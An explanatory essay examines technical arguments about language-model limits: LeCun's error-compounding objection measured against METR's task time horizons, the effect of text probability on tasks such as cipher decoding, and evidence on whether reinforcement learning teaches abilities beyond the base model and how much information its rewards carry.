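A language model generates text autoregressively, meaning that it produces one token at a time and conditions each on those before it. LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, put a well-known objection to this on a slide for a talk at Harvard. Suppose that each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

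$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the probability of a correct answer is about one half when $n$ is 69 tokens and about one in 23,000 when $n$ is 1,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and that autoregressive language models are doomed. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, he repeated this conclusion at a seminar in New York in September 2025.

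The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on whether the formula describes a real model. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that no later token can repair an earlier one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman replied that a model might correct itself and drift back towards the truth.

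Equal risk at every token is implausible because most tokens in a text are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. If the model might get only 20 of the 1,000 tokens wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 at each of those, the answer is right 82% of the time.

Correction makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, as before, but returns from a wrong path to a correct one with probability 0.1 per step. In the long run it is on a correct path $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or 91%, of the time, and this figure doesn't fall as the text gets longer. A blog post, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), makes the general point that if a model with recoverable errors fits the data better, the error-compounding argument doesn't describe the system correctly, even though its algebra is sound.

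The next-token loss also does not determine $\varepsilon$, which depends on the rest of the training recipe. If the error rate keeps falling, the formula allows answers of any length. Wies and colleagues use essentially the same arithmetic to reach an encouraging conclusion. They prove that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at the individual steps. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000, that chance is at most 1%. The formula implies a permanent limit only if $\varepsilon$ must stay high, and LeCun needed a reason for that beyond the fact that a model generates tokens in order.

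### Measured task lengths

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. For each agent, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to this human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

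The table shows how much these horizons have changed. The first five rows are from an update that METR (2026) published in January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The last row is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
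| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |

The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about 270-fold. All of these models generate text one token at a time, so GPT-4's failures at long tasks were not a permanent consequence of autoregression. The models' outputs are also far longer than an error rate of 0.01 would permit. A 500-line program is about 5,000 tokens long, and a model would need an $\varepsilon$ below 0.00014 to have an even chance of writing it without an uncorrected error.

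LeCun's argument did identify a real weakness in earlier agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. But the paper behind that post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. In the formula's terms, $\varepsilon$ fell and the assumption that errors are never corrected stopped being true.

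The pattern of failures does not look like independent errors either. METR runs each agent six times on each task. Its page tracking these measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came at a constant random rate, an agent with GPT-5's time horizon would have the same result in all six runs on at most about 7% of such tasks, but the observed share was about two thirds. This suggests that whether the agent fails depends much more on the particular task than on how many chances it has had to make a mistake.

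Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from steady compounding. He re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Under a constant failure rate, an agent that completed half of all 30-minute tasks would complete about 95% of 2-minute ones. Fithian's result also means that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the growth in the table does not show a steady rise in ability.

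METR's measurements have other limitations, which matter more for the highest values. A time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work on its own. The people used for comparison are skilled but new to the project, so a regular employee might be considerably faster. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In March it corrected a statistical error that affected the values in the table, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy".

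A success rate of 50% is also a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the chart does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter but follow a similar trend. It doesn't publish them for 99%, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If failures arrived at a constant rate, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The evidence above is against a constant rate, but nobody has measured the actual 99% horizon.

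Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and other tools around the model. METR's agents have such tools, and an agent that runs its program can use the error message to correct its mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. The network still writes one token after another and the tools are ordinary software, so a defender of LeCun who called this the redesign he asked for would be reading him generously.

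Something like the original formula does hold for some tasks. If a model gets each of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems right half the time and never checks its answers, its chance of solving them all is negligible. METR does not count such a set as a thousand-hour task, because the problems can be split among many workers.

Real work may be closer to this than METR's tasks are, since mistakes in it are often hard to detect. METR's agents do worse on messier tasks, and considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that the tasks AI can complete inside those companies are much shorter than the METR trend suggests, and that their length grew more slowly between June and October 2026.

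METR has since tried to measure this difference in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the main results. The new set includes much longer tasks, and some abilities continue to grow exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The assumption that errors go uncorrected is most plausible for this kind of work, where no test shows the model its mistakes. Limited to such work, the claim would be much narrower than LeCun's and would be about feedback instead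 of autoregression.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues drew a more modest conclusion from the same fact, that language models learn to predict text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they reasoned that the probability of a text will influence these models even in tasks where it should make no difference. They therefore expected the models to do worse when the correct output is an unusual sentence, and worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones.

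A perfect next-word predictor would not have this weakness, so it does not follow from the loss alone. If a text labels a passage as a coded message and then gives its translation, the best prediction is the correct translation, however odd. The expected weakness appears only when the model's decoding is uncertain and its prediction defaults to what people usually write.

Suppose a model has narrowed the translation down to two sentences, and its imperfect decoding gives odds of 4 to 1 for the correct one. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text, the combined odds are 4 to 20, and the model gives the correct sentence a probability of 17%. If the correct sentence is 20 times as common instead, the same decoding leads to combined odds of 80 to 1 and a probability of 99%.

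McCoy and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The most common version online, rot-13, shifts letters by 13 places. Decoding it takes the same simple operation for every letter, whatever the message. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence and only 13% when it was a low-probability one.

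The errors fit the explanation, since a program that had learned only the decoding rule would not make them. Models tended to turn unusual sentences into more familiar ones, and GPT-4 answered one message with the well-known saying "We are what we repeatedly do." One test message decodes to a sentence about "our way of thanking", in which a single changed letter makes an ordinary phrase improbable. Some wrong answers contained words about ciphers and decryption that were not in the message. McCoy and colleagues attribute these to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and so made related words more likely.

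o1, released in 2024, was a harder test because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. McCoy and colleagues repeated their experiments on it that year. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Later training had weakened the effect of probability, but o1 was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable text.

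Neither study shows how large the effect is in 2026 models. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check rewards the correct translation even when it is an unlikely sentence, so more of this training should reduce the effect on the tasks it covers. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a few lines that shift the letters. The effect is more likely to persist when the model has to produce the answer itself and has had little training on that kind of task, such as copying an unusual name or transcribing a sentence with a deliberate mistake.

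## Whether reinforcement learning can teach what the base model never does

Reinforcement learning with an automatic check gives a model only a score, not worked solutions to learn from, so the model has to produce the right steps itself before the reward can reinforce them. Some researchers conclude that this training can make a language model more reliable but can't teach it to solve problems that its base model never solves.

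### Groups with no right answer

The policy gradient is an average over outputs sampled from the policy, so an output that is never sampled has no effect on the weights. When every reward is 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, the update is next-token training on the model's own correct answers. GRPO adds a baseline, but if every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the policy gradient.

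If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The table gives this probability for groups of 16.

| Success rate per answer | Groups with no right answer | Average number of answers up to the first right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.998% | 1,000,000 |

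The earlier example with two answers shows how the starting probability affects the length of training. Let $z = w_A - w_B$. Raising $z$ slightly raises $\log p_A$ at a rate of $1-p_A$ and $p_A$ at a rate of $p_A(1-p_A)$. Training on a document that contains A changes $z$ in proportion to the first rate, while training on expected reward changes it in proportion to the second, which is $p_A$ times the first. With small steps, the time needed to go from a starting probability $p_0$ to even odds grows like $\log(1/p_0)$ with the document and like $1/p_0$ with the reward. Lowering $p_0$ from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the first time and multiplies the second by a thousand. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the update from a rare success, but when successes are rare enough, the average update still shrinks in proportion to $p_A$.

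A language model's success rate is never exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that the network gives every token a probability above zero, so it could in principle write any finite text. "Never solves" can therefore only mean that the model has not solved the problem in the attempts made so far. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row might still have a success rate of about 0.3%, and at that rate about one in 22 groups of 16 attempts would contain a right answer. Practice on easier questions can also raise the success rate on a hard one, so the formula supports a tendency but doesn't set a strict limit on what training can teach.

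The argument also doesn't cover all reinforcement learning. AlphaZero played against itself, so every game that didn't end in a draw gave it a win to learn from, however weak it was. A language model working on a hard proof has no equally weak opponent to beat, so it isn't guaranteed any successes.

### Counting attempts

The usual test of the prediction compares the base and trained models on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more reliable, the trained model should lead at $k = 1$ and the base model should catch up as $k$ grows. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

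Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Most were Qwen2.5 models, whose weights Alibaba has made public, and one was Llama 3.1 8B. For mathematics, they used models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models solved more problems at $k = 1$, but the base models solved more once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same for programming and visual problems, although the starting models there had already had some post-training.

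Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
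| GRPO, 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training quadrupled pass@1 on the training problems but lowered the share of them that the model could solve in 256 attempts. The choice of algorithm mattered little. Five other policy-gradient methods scored between 23.8 and 28.1 on the test problems at $k = 1$, and between 67.0 and 69.7 at $k = 256$. Three of the five finished slightly above the base model at $k = 256$, so the evidence that training adds little to the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it always narrows that range.

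Results on individual problems support the same reading. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a run of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses can distort such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had given at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They could check only a handful of the hardest AIME problems, but found valid solutions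 to most of them. Luck is less likely to distort the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, a procedure known as distillation, scored higher than its base model at every $k$. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on another model's solutions, using the same starting model and dataset. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 55.2%, the fine-tuned model 66.9% and the base model 63.2%. This is what the formulas suggest, because the next-token loss can raise the probability of a solution that the model has never produced.

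### Similar scores by other means

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour solutions it already has, there should be other ways to bring them out. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to do this without changing any weights or using an answer key. Their method samples whole answers with probability proportional to $p(x)^4$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for answer $x$. An answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely. Summing $p(x)^4$ over all possible answers is infeasible, so the method starts from a draft, repeatedly rewrites everything after a random point, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep.

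Lowering the temperature is a simpler way to favour likely text. It sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, so it can favour different tokens than sampling from a power of the complete answer's probability. In Karan and Du's example, the first token "a" has one possible continuation, with a total probability of 0.40, while "b" has two, with 0.25 each. A lower temperature favours "b", which is more likely overall at 0.50, but sampling from the power favours "a", which leads to the likeliest complete answer.

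On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. On programming problems, which the GRPO training had not covered, the method scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. Lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%, about two thirds of the gain from GRPO. The full method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so training still takes less compute overall for a model that many people will use. The method's most impressive result, 73.2% against GRPO's 13.4% on programming with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, probably reflects a poor GRPO run, because the model scored 21.3% before training.

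In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to an earlier step. For each kind, they found a vector that produces the same behaviour when added to the base model's activations. They built hybrids in which the base model generates the text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the trained model's activations determine which vector to add.

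For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the gap between base and trained model on mathematics problems. If a base model scored 50% and the trained one 90%, such a hybrid would score about 80%. The program steered only around 5 to 12% of the tokens. For four distilled models, the hybrids closed an average of 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

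The hybrids don't show that the base model could have done as well without reinforcement learning, because they still need the trained model to choose when to take each step. The vectors may also contain some of what training added, since the researchers fitted them to predict the trained model's next token. But the large difference between the two kinds of training agrees with the pass@k results, which come from a quite different method.

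*RL in Name Only?* reports that repeated supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers, both right and wrong, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO on GSM8K and on a number puzzle called Countdown. The source of the training text (the model itself or a stronger one) seems to matter more than the update rule.

### The case for new abilities

The best-known evidence on the other side is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. They used GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model exploring, including a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced. On some tasks, the starting model failed every attempt while the trained model always succeeded. They concluded that reinforcement learning can discover solutions entirely absent from the starting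 model if it runs long enough on sufficiently unfamiliar tasks. However, their starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a base model.

Wu and colleagues, working with four of the *ProRL* researchers, later tested the released models with at least 1,024 attempts per question and up to 16,384 on some tasks. Many apparently new abilities turned out to be ones the starting model already had but rarely showed. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model still did better at the largest number of attempts.

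On some tasks, the trained model's lead also reversed with more attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, it scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the starting model's 40% with 1,024. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Losses also outnumbered gains in every other model Wu and colleagues tested. In the larger models both numbers were small; one with 14 billion weights had 8 gains and 23 losses.

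Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a test with 8,192 attempts per model will record a gain 23% of the time and a loss just as often. Because this effect produces gains and losses equally, it does not explain why there were more than three times as many losses as gains. Lucky guesses might explain part of that imbalance on AIME problems, where the starting model varies its answers more and 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. They are a less likely explanation for the similar imbalance on tasks outside mathematics, where there were 39 gains and 113 losses.

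### Old steps made reliable

Even the tasks on which the trained model keeps its lead may not involve anything new. Byrnes, who does not think *ProRL* proved its conclusion, offers an example. Suppose that a problem takes twenty steps and that the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the problem with probability

$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

and nobody could afford enough attempts to see a success. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the probability becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. A pass@k test would report an ability that the base model lacked, even though the base model could already do every step.

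The example doesn't explain how training gets started, since the model would never receive a reward for the complete solution. Training could start on shorter problems instead. The model solves a problem with two such steps 1% of the time, so about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a right answer. If practice on these problems raised the success rate on each step to 80%, the model would solve the twenty-step problem about 1.2% of the time, and about 17% of groups would contain a right answer. The model could then learn to solve a problem that had seemed hopeless, even though it never learns anything from groups with only wrong answers.

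Reinforcement learning can teach a model what its base model never does only if better steps can earn a higher reward before all the steps are right. This isn't possible when the task is to learn the parity of a hidden subset of bits, because a nearly correct guess at the subset predicts the parity no better than chance.

Whether training adds a new ability or makes steps the base model already knew reliable matters less for predicting what a trained model can do than the debate suggests. A model that can carry out a cyberattack 36% of the time is equally dangerous whether or not its base model knew each step. A developer would be making a serious mistake to conclude that the trained model will be safe because the base model never completed the whole task in thousands of attempts.

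The distinction does affect how to make the forecast. If Byrnes is right, an evaluator can test the steps separately, where a success rate of 10% shows up within a few dozen attempts, and learn which longer tasks training might make possible. But the evaluator has to know the steps in advance and estimate how reliable training will make them. A model would solve the twenty-step problem 1.2% of the time if each step reaches 80% reliability, and 36% of the time if each reaches 95%. The GRPO formula doesn't provide that estimate. How fast the steps improve depends partly on how much information each reward carries, and researchers have begun to fit curves that relate performance to the amount of reinforcement learning.

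### Random rewards

An experiment with meaningless rewards shows how far a result can depart from the formula. If the reward is a coin toss, it is independent of the output, so the expected gradient is the average reward multiplied by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights, so training should make the model drift at random, with no systematic improvement.

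Shao and colleagues trained models with random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate that followed, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models and the fully open OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

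One explanation for the gains involves GRPO's clipping rule, which the calculation above leaves out. Clipping can make the expected update slightly different from zero, and Shao and colleagues argue that it amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it with mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* describes work by other researchers, who calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the model.

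Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards leads the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training problems do not overlap with Qwen's training data, and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. But the test problems could still be contaminated even if the training problems are not, and other researchers found the contamination in MATH500.

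The effect also occurs in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts that had an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Prompts with only the random tokens led to a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. A different checkpoint of OLMo 2 changed less when trained on identical outputs and rewards.

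No one could have predicted these results from the algorithm's description alone, because they depend on the starting weights, the wording of the prompts and possibly a clipping rule that programmers added for stability. The results support the view that much of what reinforcement learning brings out was already in the model, since random rewards contain no information about mathematics. They also weaken the evidence from other studies that rely heavily on Qwen models and older benchmarks, including some of those above. A gain from correct rewards is more informative if researchers also report the results of training with random rewards.

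### Open problems in mathematics

Language models have recently produced results on several previously unsolved problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which comes from a question by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. No one had written down the answers for the models to memorise, so these results show that the complete systems can do mathematics that was not in their training text, but they don't show which stage of training made this possible. Byrnes observes that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the unit distance result using concepts they already had, which is consistent with the proof being a new combination of familiar steps. However, the same is true of many proofs by people, and nobody concludes that those proofs contain nothing new.

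Outsiders can't settle the question by experiment. The companies behind these systems have not published their training recipes or released the base models, so nobody else can sample a base model on the same problems or repeat the reinforcement learning with random rewards. For some results, such as one on the Jacobian conjecture, the model's reasoning is also unavailable. Even if outsiders could sample a base model and it failed thousands of times, they couldn't tell whether it had no way of constructing the solution or was only unlikely to produce the twenty familiar steps in a row that the solution required.

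## How much information a reward carries

If a language model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then gives a wrong answer, a pass-or-fail check provides only one training signal, that the attempt failed. A written solution of the same length would have provided 10,000 correct next tokens. Some writers infer from this that reinforcement learning changes a language model only a little, and that most of its abilities come from imitation.

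### Bits per attempt

An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so a surprising event carries more than an expected one. If a model passes a check with probability $p$, the average information in the reward, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The number of tokens in the attempt makes no difference.

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
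|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues, explains why a policy gradient update can't carry more information about what the trainers reward than the advantage does. Anyone who has the model and its output can calculate the direction of the update without knowing the reward, so only the advantage depends on what the trainers reward.

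In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. Each attempt supplied at most one bit, so the whole run supplied at most about 320,000 bits. If the answers were random ten-digit phone numbers, which take about 33 bits each, the run could teach the model at most about 9,600 of them. In practice the model would learn none, because it would never guess a number correctly.

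The comparison with imitation depends on how many answers are possible, as readers of Dwarkesh Patel's blog pointed out. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these are also the chances of each being right. Reading the right answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while guessing and being told only "right" or "wrong" provides 0.91. With two possible answers, both methods provide the same amount of information, since a wrong guess reveals the right answer. The gap is large for language models because a long text has an enormous number of alternatives.

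The bound also doesn't cover all reinforcement learning. Graded rewards can carry more than one bit, and a model-based method can learn from everything it observes during an attempt. DeepMind's Go programs learned to match the move probabilities that a search produced. One of the same readers estimates that these probabilities carry hundreds of bits per game.

### The gap per unit of compute

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. For reinforcement learning, he assumes attempts of at least 10,000 tokens on hard mathematics and about a million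 on long software tasks. A pass-or-fail reward then provides less than 0.0001 bits per token on the mathematics and less than 0.000001 on the software tasks. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

These figures are ceilings on what a model could learn. To check the figure of 3 bits per token, Ord divides GPT-4's estimated storage capacity by its number of training tokens and gets the same result, but the calculation assumes that each weight stores about 30 bits. Schulman and colleagues cite experiments in which networks stored 2 bits per weight. At that rate GPT-4 could have stored only about 0.2 bits per token, which is still far more than the rewards provide. Ord also acknowledges that information varies in value, since much of the information in pretraining data is the exact wording of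 things like hasty online comments.

In July 2026 Byrnes inferred that if reinforcement learning takes half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. This figure assumes that reinforcement learning provides 10,000 times less information than the other half of training for the same compute. He added that it would also account for only 0.01% of the changes to the weights, unless the learning rates are drastically different.

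A commenter objected that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Reinforcing a successful attempt raises the probability of every token in it, much as training on the same text would. Most of what changes therefore depends on the text, even though the reward determines whether it is reinforced. In the earlier example with two answers, a GRPO step moved each weight by 0.43, about half as far as a next-token step on the right answer. Byrnes's 0.01% is thus an estimate of information about the task and a poor guide to how far the weights move.

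Another commenter asked why companies would spend a fifth or more of their compute on such a poor source of information. Byrnes answered that companies can still value a small change highly, and he reworded his claim to be about information instead of capabilities. Developers may also do more than plain reinforcement learning, such as giving a model hints until it solves a problem, then removing the hints and training on the resulting text. One commenter guessed that such methods could change the estimate more than tenfold, but outsiders don't know how widely companies use them.

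### Training very few parameters

The count makes a testable prediction. If rewards carry so little information, a model should need very little new storage to learn from them.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model's weights. The number of parameters is nearly ten times the 320,000 bits in the experiment above, so Schulman and colleagues expected a rank-1 adapter to be enough.

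In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within the noise of the runs. These experiments used Llama because Qwen's developers had pretrained their models on data chosen to improve mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different sizes learned at almost the same pace as full training, and the models' reasoning grew longer in the same way. In supervised training, by contrast, small adapters fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity.

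Three million parameters is still a lot, so the result doesn't show how few would be enough. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer. Its adapter multiplies a handful of trained numbers by fixed random matrices and adds the result to the model's weights. Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO on hard mathematics problems. The first and last rows come from an earlier study.

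| Trained parameters | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, a model with 13 trained parameters scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes a model store every detail of the example solutions, whereas rewards indicate which details matter for the answer. The size of the GSM8K gain is uncertain because they report two scores for the untrained model, 76% and 88.2%.

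Llama models needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen similar problems, which would also make the random-reward experiments harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues propose that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training mainly changed the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. If so, the 208 bits only made the model use mathematics it already knew.

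### Changed weights and lost skills

Comparing models' weights before and after training provides further evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5 to 30% of the weights in the published models they examined. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it changed 14% of the weights over more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94%.

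Much of this difference is due to rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a format with only about two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight are lost, so a weight of 0.02 can't register a change of less than about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a common optimiser moves a weight by about 0.000001 per step. Even if the program accumulates these changes at higher precision, the stored weight stays the same for about 80 steps in one direction. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training in a more precise format and found identical performance, but no weights stayed unchanged.

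Rounding may not fully explain why reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing bias visible, and finds that reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to a matrix's main directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues. The share of changed weights is a poor measure of information because it depends on the number format, the learning rate and the length of the run.

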